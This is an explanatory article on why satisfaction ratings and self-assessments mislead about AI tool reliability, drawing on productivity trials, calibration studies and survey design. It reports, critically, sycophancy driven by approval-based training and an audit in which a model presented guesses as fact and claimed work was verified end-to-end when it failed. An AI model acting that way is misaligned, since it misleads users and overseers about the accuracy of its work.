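A tool's agreement with its user can be good evidence that an answer is right if the tool reached that answer independently. Suppose a lawyer and an AI assistant are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or 94%. If the assistant instead repeats the answer she suggested in her question, they will always agree but be right only 80% of the time. The agreement looks the same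 to her in both cases, but in the second it gives her no reason to be more confident.

### Why training on approval can raise ratings and errors together

These features come partly from how developers train language models. Developers commonly have people compare answers and choose the ones they like better, then adjust the model to produce more answers of that kind. Some also use ratings from ordinary users. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. OpenAI thought this had helped to weaken another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

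This kind of training makes a model more accurate if people can recognise errors, since they will prefer correct answers to wrong ones. If they can't, the training doesn't penalise errors, but it can still reward answers for being longer, more confident or more agreeable. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why models produce overly convincing explanations. Another possible cause they give is that a model writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the text most likely to follow an answer is text that supports it.

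In a hypothetical example, a developer has two versions of an assistant. The more polished version writes longer, more confident answers but makes more mistakes. If users prefer that version, approval and errors rise together.

| | Plain version | Polished version |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of correct answers that users approve | 80% | 90% |
| Share of wrong answers that users approve | 50% | 80% |
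| Overall approval | 77% | 88.5% |
| Wrong answers that users approve, per 100 answers | 5 | 12 |

A developer who chose by user approval would pick the polished version, and training that rewarded approval would push the model toward polished answers. The polished version would get more approval even if all its answers were wrong, because users approve 80% of its wrong answers and only 77% of the plain version's answers overall.

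Polishing the answers also makes each approval less informative. Users of the plain version are 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one, but users of the polished version are only about 1.1 times as likely. The firm's survey would then show more satisfied lawyers, even though their satisfaction would be weaker evidence that the tool is reliable.

Real training does reward accuracy to some extent. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users do notice many errors. Developers can also reward a model for answers they have checked, such as code that passes its tests. The danger of raising confidence without raising accuracy is greatest for work that users can't easily check.

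### When a cue is informative

Cues are still worth some attention. Chanda and colleagues found that, on 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians saw a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they didn't.

Those percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting citation | 143 | 11 |
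| No supporting citation | 25 | 13 |

Physicians saw support for 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which makes support modest evidence that an answer is right. The absence of support was more informative, since it was about 3.6 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. It therefore makes sense for someone using CORA to treat a missing citation as a warning, but not to take much comfort from one that seems to fit.

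The physicians' decisions also show that they relied too heavily on whether they saw a supporting citation. Among cases where either CORA or the physician's first answer was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 (84%) where the physician saw a supporting citation, so it made sense to defer to it more often then. Without one, CORA was still right in 50 of 75 cases (67%), but physicians adopted its correct answer only about a third of the time. They gave up some correct answers because they saw a supporting citation, and rejected a good deal of correct advice because they didn't.

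Stated confidence can be informative too. When Fregosi and colleagues' simulated AI expressed confidence that matched how likely its answers were to be right, people made much better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues' matched wording worked because it was based on the model's own probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones. In both cases, the cue was related to whether the answer was correct. Length still swayed people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, even though it was unrelated to correctness.

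Hesitant wording is useful when a model hesitates mainly over its wrong answers. But users prefer confident answers, so training a model on their approval may remove the hesitation without correcting the mistakes.

A cue that helps people choose between one tool's answers may also mislead them about which tool is better. Suppose a vendor adds citations to every summary the contract firm's assistant writes. The citations may help the lawyers spot some bad summaries. But the lawyers' opinion of the assistant is likely to rise whether or not it reads contracts any better, and a survey can't separate the two effects.

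The firm can measure how well its own cues indicate accuracy by checking a sample of summaries against the contracts and counting, as in the table above, how often right and wrong summaries came with a citation that seemed to support them. Its lawyers can also check answers more directly than the physicians could. A textbook passage can describe the right disease without settling what is wrong with the patient, but a contract's wording is what the summary is supposed to report, so a lawyer can check the summary by reading the full cited clause and any clauses that modify it.

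## How people judge their own work with an AI tool

Many surveys, including Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, ask whether an AI tool has improved the respondent's work. This may seem easier to answer than how often the tool is wrong, because people know their own work. But the answer depends on two estimates:

perceived improvement = believed performance with the tool − believed performance without it

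A lawyer who spends 40 minutes on a lease with her firm's AI assistant knows roughly how long the work took, but she can only guess how long it would have taken without the assistant. She can't redo the lease alone as a fair test because she has already read it. Leases she handled before the firm bought the assistant are a poor comparison if they were longer or simpler, or if she has gained experience since.

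Researchers avoid this problem with random assignment. If a coin toss decides which tasks people may use AI for, the two sets of tasks should be about equally hard on average. The difference in average completion time is then an estimate of the tool's effect.

### A trial in which developers misjudged the effect of AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's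 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

The confidence interval for the increase in task time runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from what the developers believed.

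The developers recorded their own times, so they probably misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. If a task took 119 minutes with AI, a developer who believed that AI had cut the time by 20% must have thought it would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The trial's estimate implies that it would have taken 100.

The participants could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well, but they were wrong about whether AI increased or reduced their total time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

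The developers could not easily have corrected their estimates from their own records. Each completed about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours. With so few tasks, one long one in either group could hide the tool's effect. Even across all 246 tasks, the simple averages overstated the slowdown. Tasks with AI took 34% longer, but they also happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure adjusts for that.

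Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on screen. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown:

- The developers were too optimistic about how useful AI would be.
- They already knew their projects very well.
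- The projects were large and complex, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. That might have made slow work feel fast, in line with Yeh and Wickens' research on perceived workload, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers had given up speed to make the work easier.

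The trial measured time, not errors. The finished code was of similar quality with and without AI, and other developers usually reviewed it before it became part of a project. The developers knew that the AI made mistakes, since they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and most reported making major changes to its code. They still believed that the tool had saved them time.

### Why the slowdown does not describe current tools

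In February, METR (2026) published estimates from a second trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks in total. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the estimates are probably lower bounds on how much AI helped. By then, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

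Withholding tasks from a trial can lower its estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. If she submits only the six, the trial will measure a 5% saving, although the average over all ten is 23%.

This argument depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will help with most. Developers in the 2025 trial were badly wrong about the average effect, but they may still rank tasks correctly. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore treats the results as very weak evidence of how much the effect had grown, although its conversations with participants suggested that AI was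 helping them more than in early 2025.

Later evidence points to larger gains. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what the company's researchers could produce. The calculation assumes that the newer code is as good as the old and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even so, the 19% slowdown is a poor estimate for the tools that programmers have now. It is still evidence that experienced people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it saves them time.

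### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of time saved can exaggerate a tool's value. METR (2026) analysed how seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. They finished the tasks they did with it between about 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on the real benefit, because someone who does certain tasks ten times as fast is unlikely to produce ten times as much value.

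People change what they work on when an AI tool speeds up some of their tasks. METR (2026) explained this in a May note with the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. Each document or code change takes an hour, so she completes four of each. An AI tool then halves the time a code change takes. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now completes four documents and eight code changes.

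There are three ways to describe her gain:

- Old tasks: her previous day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- New tasks: her present day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a gain of 50%.
- Value: her gain depends on how much the four extra code changes are worth.

METR illustrates value with a formula in which documents and code changes are worth more in combination:

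value = √(number of documents × number of code changes)

On this formula, the value of her day rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. The three answers spread out as the tool gets faster:

| Measure of the gain | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value | 41% | 124% |
| New tasks | 50% | 200% |

Value falls between the other two if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each task. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this. Someone who wrongly believes that AI makes a task faster may do more of it and get less done that day, so in practice value can fall outside that range.

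A user can work much faster with AI without producing much more of value. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Her other work is no faster. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report working almost four times as fast. But without AI she would never have built the website, and it may hardly matter to her research.

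Neither measure takes account of errors that the respondent hasn't noticed.

### What technical workers said in 2026

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, doctoral students, founders and managers. One question was about speed, and three differently worded questions were about value, meaning what the respondent, their team or their managers would find valuable.

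| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Change in speed, early 2026 | 3x |
| Change in value, early 2026, on three measures | 1.4x to 2x |
| Change in value in March 2025, looking back | 1.3x |
| Change in value expected in March 2027 | 2.5x |

The same people reported at least one and a half times as much benefit from the tools when asked about speed as when asked about value. METR had expected an even larger gap.

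METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four possible reasons:

- Its staff know that people have overestimated AI's benefits before, and have corrected their answers towards the truth.
- They have the same knowledge but have corrected too far.
- They do different kinds of work.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, what people had read about earlier users changed their ratings. Similarly, in the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, a stated accuracy figure changed people's trust.

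The respondents may not be typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. About 70% of respondents received payment, averaging $200. People who answer a long survey about AI may have unusually strong views on it, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

METR checked whether people's answers agreed with each other. The value measures correlated moderately, and only 10 of the original 359 respondents gave answers so inconsistent that METR removed them. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep access to AI tools for that month, which broadly fits with finding them valuable. But consistent answers can still be wrong, as they were in the 2025 trial, where developers forecast a time saving of 24% and later reported one of 20%.

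Looking at the work itself is a stronger check. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could find public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the increase. This is a small sample of the most extreme claims, so it is weak evidence about someone who answered 1.5x.

METR considers the average answers plausible but possibly too high. The only study it knows of that measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people is its own 2025 trial, which found a gap of about 40 percentage points. Subtracting that amount from the 2026 answers would be a mistake, because the tools had improved greatly by then and nobody has measured how accurate these respondents' estimates were.

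### Guessing a test score

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge the accuracy of work they do with AI. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once on each question. Afterwards, they guessed how many they had got right.

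The second study had 452 participants, and 207 of them worked without AI. This time the researchers promised a bonus for accurate guesses.

| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the first study, nobody scored more than 16, so the average guess was higher than the best result.

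In the second study, AI raised people's scores but did not make them any better at judging those scores. People without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so the headline of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further than this study supports. The first study did find more overestimation with AI, but it compared its participants with people from an earlier experiment by other researchers. The second study is the better comparison because its two groups did the same task under the same conditions.

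Fernandes and colleagues also asked the first group how many questions they would have got right without AI. The average answer was 11.6, so they believed AI had raised their scores by about 4.9 points. In the earlier experiment, 3,543 people had answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5, which puts the real gain at about 3.5 points, less than the group believed.

Comparing the two groups in the second study gives a much better answer. The average guess was 3.5 points higher with AI than without it, and the average score was 3.6 points higher. Each group's average guess was almost four points too high, so the errors cancelled out in the comparison. An organisation that gave a tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff could therefore learn something by asking both halves how well they had done, without asking anyone to imagine how they would have done otherwise. This method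 fails if the tool changes how much people overrate their work, and only checking the work against ground truth can rule that out.

People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test, and their average guess was too low in all five conditions, with or without AI. They guessed too low by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other help, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. A manager therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard amount from everyone's self-assessment.

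### Whether knowledge, payment or feedback helps

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether people who know more about AI judge their work with it more accurately, using a questionnaire in which people rated their own knowledge of AI. Those who claimed more technical understanding did not score any higher, but they overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second.

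Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlations account for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors, which is too little to support much of a warning. They also don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, since someone who overrates her logic may also overrate her knowledge of AI. Still, the results give no reason to trust a self-assessment more because it comes from an enthusiast.

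The promised bonus didn't help much either, as people with AI overestimated themselves by about as much in the second study as in the first. Aalto University suggests that people might judge themselves better if they prompted the AI more than once per question, since many just pasted the question in and accepted the answer, but neither study tested this suggestion.

In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) tested feedback by asking participants to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and years of education. Participants stated their confidence in each decision, then learned whether they were right and whether their confidence had been appropriate.

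In the first study, 128 people judged 20 cases without AI. Cau and Spano called someone overconfident if her average confidence was more than five points above her accuracy. By that standard, 116 people were overconfident, 11 were well calibrated and one was underconfident.

The labels are rough, because chance affects a score on 20 cases. A person who was always 60% confident and had a true accuracy of 60% would be labeled "well calibrated" only about half the time. There was also little room for underconfidence, since average accuracy was about 61% and even a guess has a 50% chance of being right. But chance would make people look overconfident and underconfident about equally often, so it can't explain a split of 116 to one.

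In the second study, 159 people did the same practice round, saw a summary of their own calibration, and then judged another 20 cases. One group had no AI. A second group made a decision, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then decided again. A third group received AI help in a form that depended on their practice results.

| | Accuracy: practice | Accuracy: main task | Calibration error: practice | Calibration error: main task |
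|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| AI after a first decision | 62.9% | 70.3% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Personalised AI | 60.7% | 67.1% | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Without AI, feedback did not change people's calibration. After they saw the gap between their confidence and their accuracy, it was just as wide in the next 20 cases.

Calibration error halved among people who saw the AI's answer after making their own decision. Cau and Spano attribute this mainly to people copying the AI rather than to better self-assessment. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 cases and its confidence figures were accurate, so anyone who moved towards its answers and confidence would become better calibrated. Copying an overconfident AI could make people's calibration worse.

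### A tool can improve work and still be unreliable

None of these results directly measures how well people rate a tool's reliability. METR's developers misjudged time, and Cau and Spano's participants misjudged their own decisions. Someone could make either mistake and still have a fair idea of how often the tool was wrong.

Even a person who judged her own work perfectly would not be reporting the tool's error rate. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 out of 20 on the logic questions, so it was wrong 32% of the time. People working alone got about half of the questions wrong, so using ChatGPT still raised their scores by more than three points, and users could truthfully have said that it improved their work.

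The benefit also depends on who is using the tool. In the second logic study, 30 of the 207 people without AI scored higher than ChatGPT's average. Copying all its answers would probably have lowered their scores, while most of the others would have gained. If the contract firm's junior lawyers say the assistant improves their work and the senior lawyers say it doesn't, both groups may be right, even though the assistant's error rate is the same for both. If people spend enough time finding and fixing a tool's mistakes, it can slow them down even when the finished work has no errors.

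Fernandes and colleagues asked one question about the tool itself. After the first study, participants estimated how many of the 20 questions the AI would have solved on its own. The average estimate was 17.7, which implies an error rate of about 11%, roughly a third of the actual rate.

That average may be inflated. The answers vary too widely for a 20-question test, so some people must have entered impossible numbers above 20. But the researchers also reported results for four groups, divided by score. The answers from two of these groups show no sign of this problem, and their averages were 17.7 and 18.0.

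Before the test, those two groups' average estimates had been 16.5 and 16.3. Using the AI on 20 questions therefore made their estimates of its reliability less accurate. One likely reason is that they could barely tell when an answer was wrong. Their average confidence was 82% in their correct answers and 77% in their incorrect ones, so they probably took most of the AI's mistakes for correct answers.

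## How survey design changes the result

Even if every lawyer at the contract firm had an accurate opinion of the assistant, a survey could still mislead management. The result depends on which lawyers answer, what they think the firm wants to hear, how management words the questions, which answer options it offers, and how it combines the responses.

### Who answers

Organisations usually survey a tool's current users. Suppose the firm gave its assistant to 100 lawyers, and 40 stopped using it within three months, many because they had found a serious mistake. Management surveys the remaining 60, and 51 say they are confident, which is 85%. If eight of the 40 who stopped are confident, the figure for all 100 lawyers is 59%. As more dissatisfied lawyers stop using the assistant, the average rating among the rest will rise, even though the assistant hasn't improved.

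A survey open to everyone can still have a biased sample, because people choose whether to respond. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude. Sixty-eight responded to posts on internal channels, and the other 64 responded to direct messages sent to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic notes that people with strong opinions of Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to respond, so it's unclear whether this raised or lowered the average.

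Anthropic also asked how Claude affected the time people spent on each type of task and the amount they produced. It included only respondents who currently used Claude for that type of task. The results for design would therefore have left out an engineer who had tried Claude for design work and given up.

### The wish to please

People may praise a product because they think the person asking about it made it. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured this effect in *“Yours is better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, using 450 interviews in Bangalore, India. People were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the product they believed the interviewer had developed, even when the alternative was identical. If that means 2.5 people chose the interviewer's product for every one who chose the other, about 71% chose it, compared with the 50% expected if people had no preference.

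Dell and colleagues found that people favoured the interviewer's product. When the interviewer was a foreign researcher who needed a translator, the preference for that product rose to five to one, or about 83% of choices. People favoured the interviewer's product even when it was obviously worse.

The effect is probably smaller when lawyers fill in an online form about another company's software. But lawyers who know which partner chose the assistant may hesitate to criticise it if that partner can see their names. Respondents to Anthropic's 2025 survey were rating their employer's product, and their answers weren't anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that they may have exaggerated the product's benefits.

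Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock point out in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes* that novelty alone can also affect how people judge a product. This is a reason to repeat a survey once staff are used to a tool.

### Wording and answer options

The wording of a question can suggest which answer the organisation expects. The question "How much has the assistant improved your contract work?" implies that it has. A lawyer who thinks her work has got worse must either object to the question or pick the lowest answer. It would be fairer to ask how the assistant has affected her work and to offer as many answers for "worse" as for "better".

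Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey* asked how AI tools had affected people's productivity a year earlier. People who got more done could choose between bands such as 0–20% and 20–40%, but people who got less done had only one answer. An engineer slowed down by 5% had to give the same answer as one slowed down by half, so nobody could work out the average loss from the responses.

Coarse options can also hide differences between good tools. Suppose lawyers tick "very confident", the top answer, whenever they believe a tool is right at least 80% of the time. They would give the same rating to a tool they believe is right 82% of the time and one they believe is right 99% of the time. This is called a ceiling effect. If nearly everyone ticks the top answer in the first survey, a second survey can't show that a new version is better, and it will show that the new version is worse only if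 people's estimates fall below 80%.

### What an average can hide

Suppose 100 lawyers rate each of two assistants from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 lawyers | 35 lawyers |
| 4 | 80 lawyers | 60 lawyers |
| 2 or 3 | 0 lawyers | 0 lawyers |
| 1 | 0 lawyers | 5 lawyers |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The five lawyers who gave Assistant B the lowest rating had each found a summary that left out a limit on their client's liability. If they had missed the omissions and given it a 4, as most of their colleagues did, its average would have been 4.35. Five serious failures therefore lowered the average by only 0.15 points, and the extra top ratings made up for that. A manager who sees only the averages will think the assistants are equally good and miss the five complaints, which are a reason to check whether Assistant B left out such clauses in other contracts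 without anyone noticing.

The averages in Anthropic's 2025 survey hid a similar split. For almost every type of task, people reported spending less time on average when they used Claude. But individual answers clustered at opposite ends of the scale, and some people reported spending significantly more time. They mostly said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code or work to understand code they hadn't written. A few gave more positive reasons, such as testing their work more thoroughly.

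### A risk assessment based on 16 answers

In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument depended on the claim that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's models now did so well on most of its automated tests of such abilities that the tests could do little to rule them out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. It had also surveyed staff when assessing an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5.

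METR, which ran the developer trials in the previous section, assessed the argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

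METR considered this a significant problem. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all 16 people had thought it was 45%, they would all have agreed that it was unlikely, even though 45% is far from "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The framing may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, a safety level that calls for stronger protections, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it considered this a minor issue.

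Five of the 16 people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

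Anthropic reasonably asked people what they had meant, but it asked only those whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one, and they had no chance to raise their answers. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the model well, because its own research had shown that people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical that people who had used a model only briefly could estimate the most it might achieve. METR considered this a significant issue and the small sample a minor one.

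METR also raised an objection that no change to the survey could have addressed. Even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, AI might still speed up research dramatically, for example by running all the experiments while people decided what to study.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it let METR publish without redactions.

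The survey may have understated what the model could do, whereas in most of the earlier examples people rated a tool too highly. It also asked about capability rather than error rate, and a tool can be very accurate at a narrow task but still unable to replace a researcher. The case is therefore evidence about how survey design can distort answers, but not about whether users overrate reliability.

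### The next survey

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar survey about a much more capable model. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four more thought there was a 50% chance that it could after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the threshold with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

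| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answer was 50% or higher | 5 (31%) | 5 (28%) |
| Still 50% or higher after follow-up | None confirmed, one unclear | No follow-up |

The published results rise from none to five, which might suggest that staff thought much more highly of the new model, while the first answers suggest almost no change. The apparent trend therefore depends on whether Anthropic followed up. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the samples were tiny and the respondents, or their understanding of the threshold, may have changed.

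Anthropic gave the survey less weight this time. It thought Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on interactions with employees and observations of their work. It acknowledged that outsiders would find the basis hard to assess, and it was less confident in the conclusion than for any earlier model.

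Anthropic also checked several claims, made by staff in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. Each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only positive claims. As in the Opus 4.6 follow-up, the checks could therefore show where staff had overrated the model but not where they had underrated it.

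### What a fourfold productivity gain means

In a separate survey, technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Very large answers affect a geometric mean less than they affect an ordinary average.

The estimate mattered because one of Anthropic's risk thresholds was AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that making staff four times as productive made progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. By its figures, doubling the pace would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the one it observed.

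Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It complained that Anthropic had not explained what productivity meant, what exactly it had asked or how seriously people had taken the survey. The figure could mean at least four things:

| Meaning | What staff would have to estimate |
|---|---|
| Faster staff | How many times as fast everyone would have to work to make up for losing AI |
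| More staff | How many times as many similar employees the company would need to make up for losing AI |
| Current work | How much longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| AI's share | How much of the work AI does |

Redwood Research thinks a company gains much more from its existing staff working four times as fast than from having four times as many staff. Measuring current work can also exaggerate AI's value, as with the academic's website in the previous section.

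On the first measure, Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.55x. If the true figure had been 4x, its median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would have fallen from four years to about 1.3 years.

It also disagreed with Anthropic about how large a gain would double the pace of progress. In its model, a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power to train models, and the rest comes from better methods. If the company has no extra computing power for experiments, then:

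overall speed-up = 1/3 + 2/3 × (staff speed-up)^0.55

If staff worked four times as fast, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress would take a staff speed-up of about 5.3 times. If staff worked 1.55 times as fast, which is Redwood Research's own guess, progress would be about 18% faster.

The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the staff speed-up needed for doubling between about 21-fold and 3.7-fold, still well below Anthropic's fortyfold. But Anthropic and Redwood Research may have been measuring different things. If the survey captured only a general impression of usefulness, an average answer of 40 might correspond to a much smaller real speed-up. That would resolve the disagreement, but it would also mean that the survey's fourfold figure did not measure how much faster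 people worked.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave more detail about what was probably the same survey. In March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The survey's definition of output at least excluded projects that people took on only because they had AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases. It also cited METR's research on developers.

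METR recommended a larger sample for Anthropic's surveys. Redwood Research was more interested in people who had thought carefully about the different meanings of productivity, even if they weren't representative of the staff. A larger sample won't help much if most people misunderstand the question in the same way. But a company that picks the respondents could pick people likely to give the answer it wants. Redwood Research also suggested that a third party conduct the survey, which would reduce that risk.

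### What later system cards rely on

Anthropic's later assessments gave more weight to other evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic looked for mistakes in a sample of 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model had presented an unchecked guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one of these, it described a reporting tool as verified "end-to-end", but the tool failed as soon as the user ran it. Anthropic used Claude to find the problems, so the counts depend on which mistakes Claude detected. Anthropic still included direct estimates of productivity in its internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research.

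In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, concluded that the model could not replace researchers, and did not list a staff survey among its main reasons. It cited a capability index that combines many test results, and METR's external testing was consistent with the conclusion. It also used an internal test called CoBench, which gives a model the records available at some past date and has it find the cause of a real problem that Anthropic's engineers solved. The test therefore has known correct answers, although another model does the grading. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and this one scored lower.

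However, Anthropic described its own day-to-day use of the model as the most important factor. That experience covers far more work than 16 survey answers, but it provides no questionnaire or responses for outsiders to check.

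## Satisfaction scores used in place of validation

An organisation that judges an AI tool by satisfaction scores assumes that work people find satisfying is more often right. Researchers can test this by having people rate pieces of work and separately checking whether each one was right. Three researchers at Amazon did this with customer service.

### A direct test

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied AI agents that handle requests such as changing an order or rebooking a flight. Another AI model played the customers, whose personalities ranged from courteous to rude. Every request had a known correct result, so a program could check whether the agent had made the right changes to the shop's or airline's records. Three people who didn't know the outcomes read 150 of the conversations and rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 7. The researchers counted scores of 5 or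 higher as satisfied.

| Panel's rating | Task completed | Task failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

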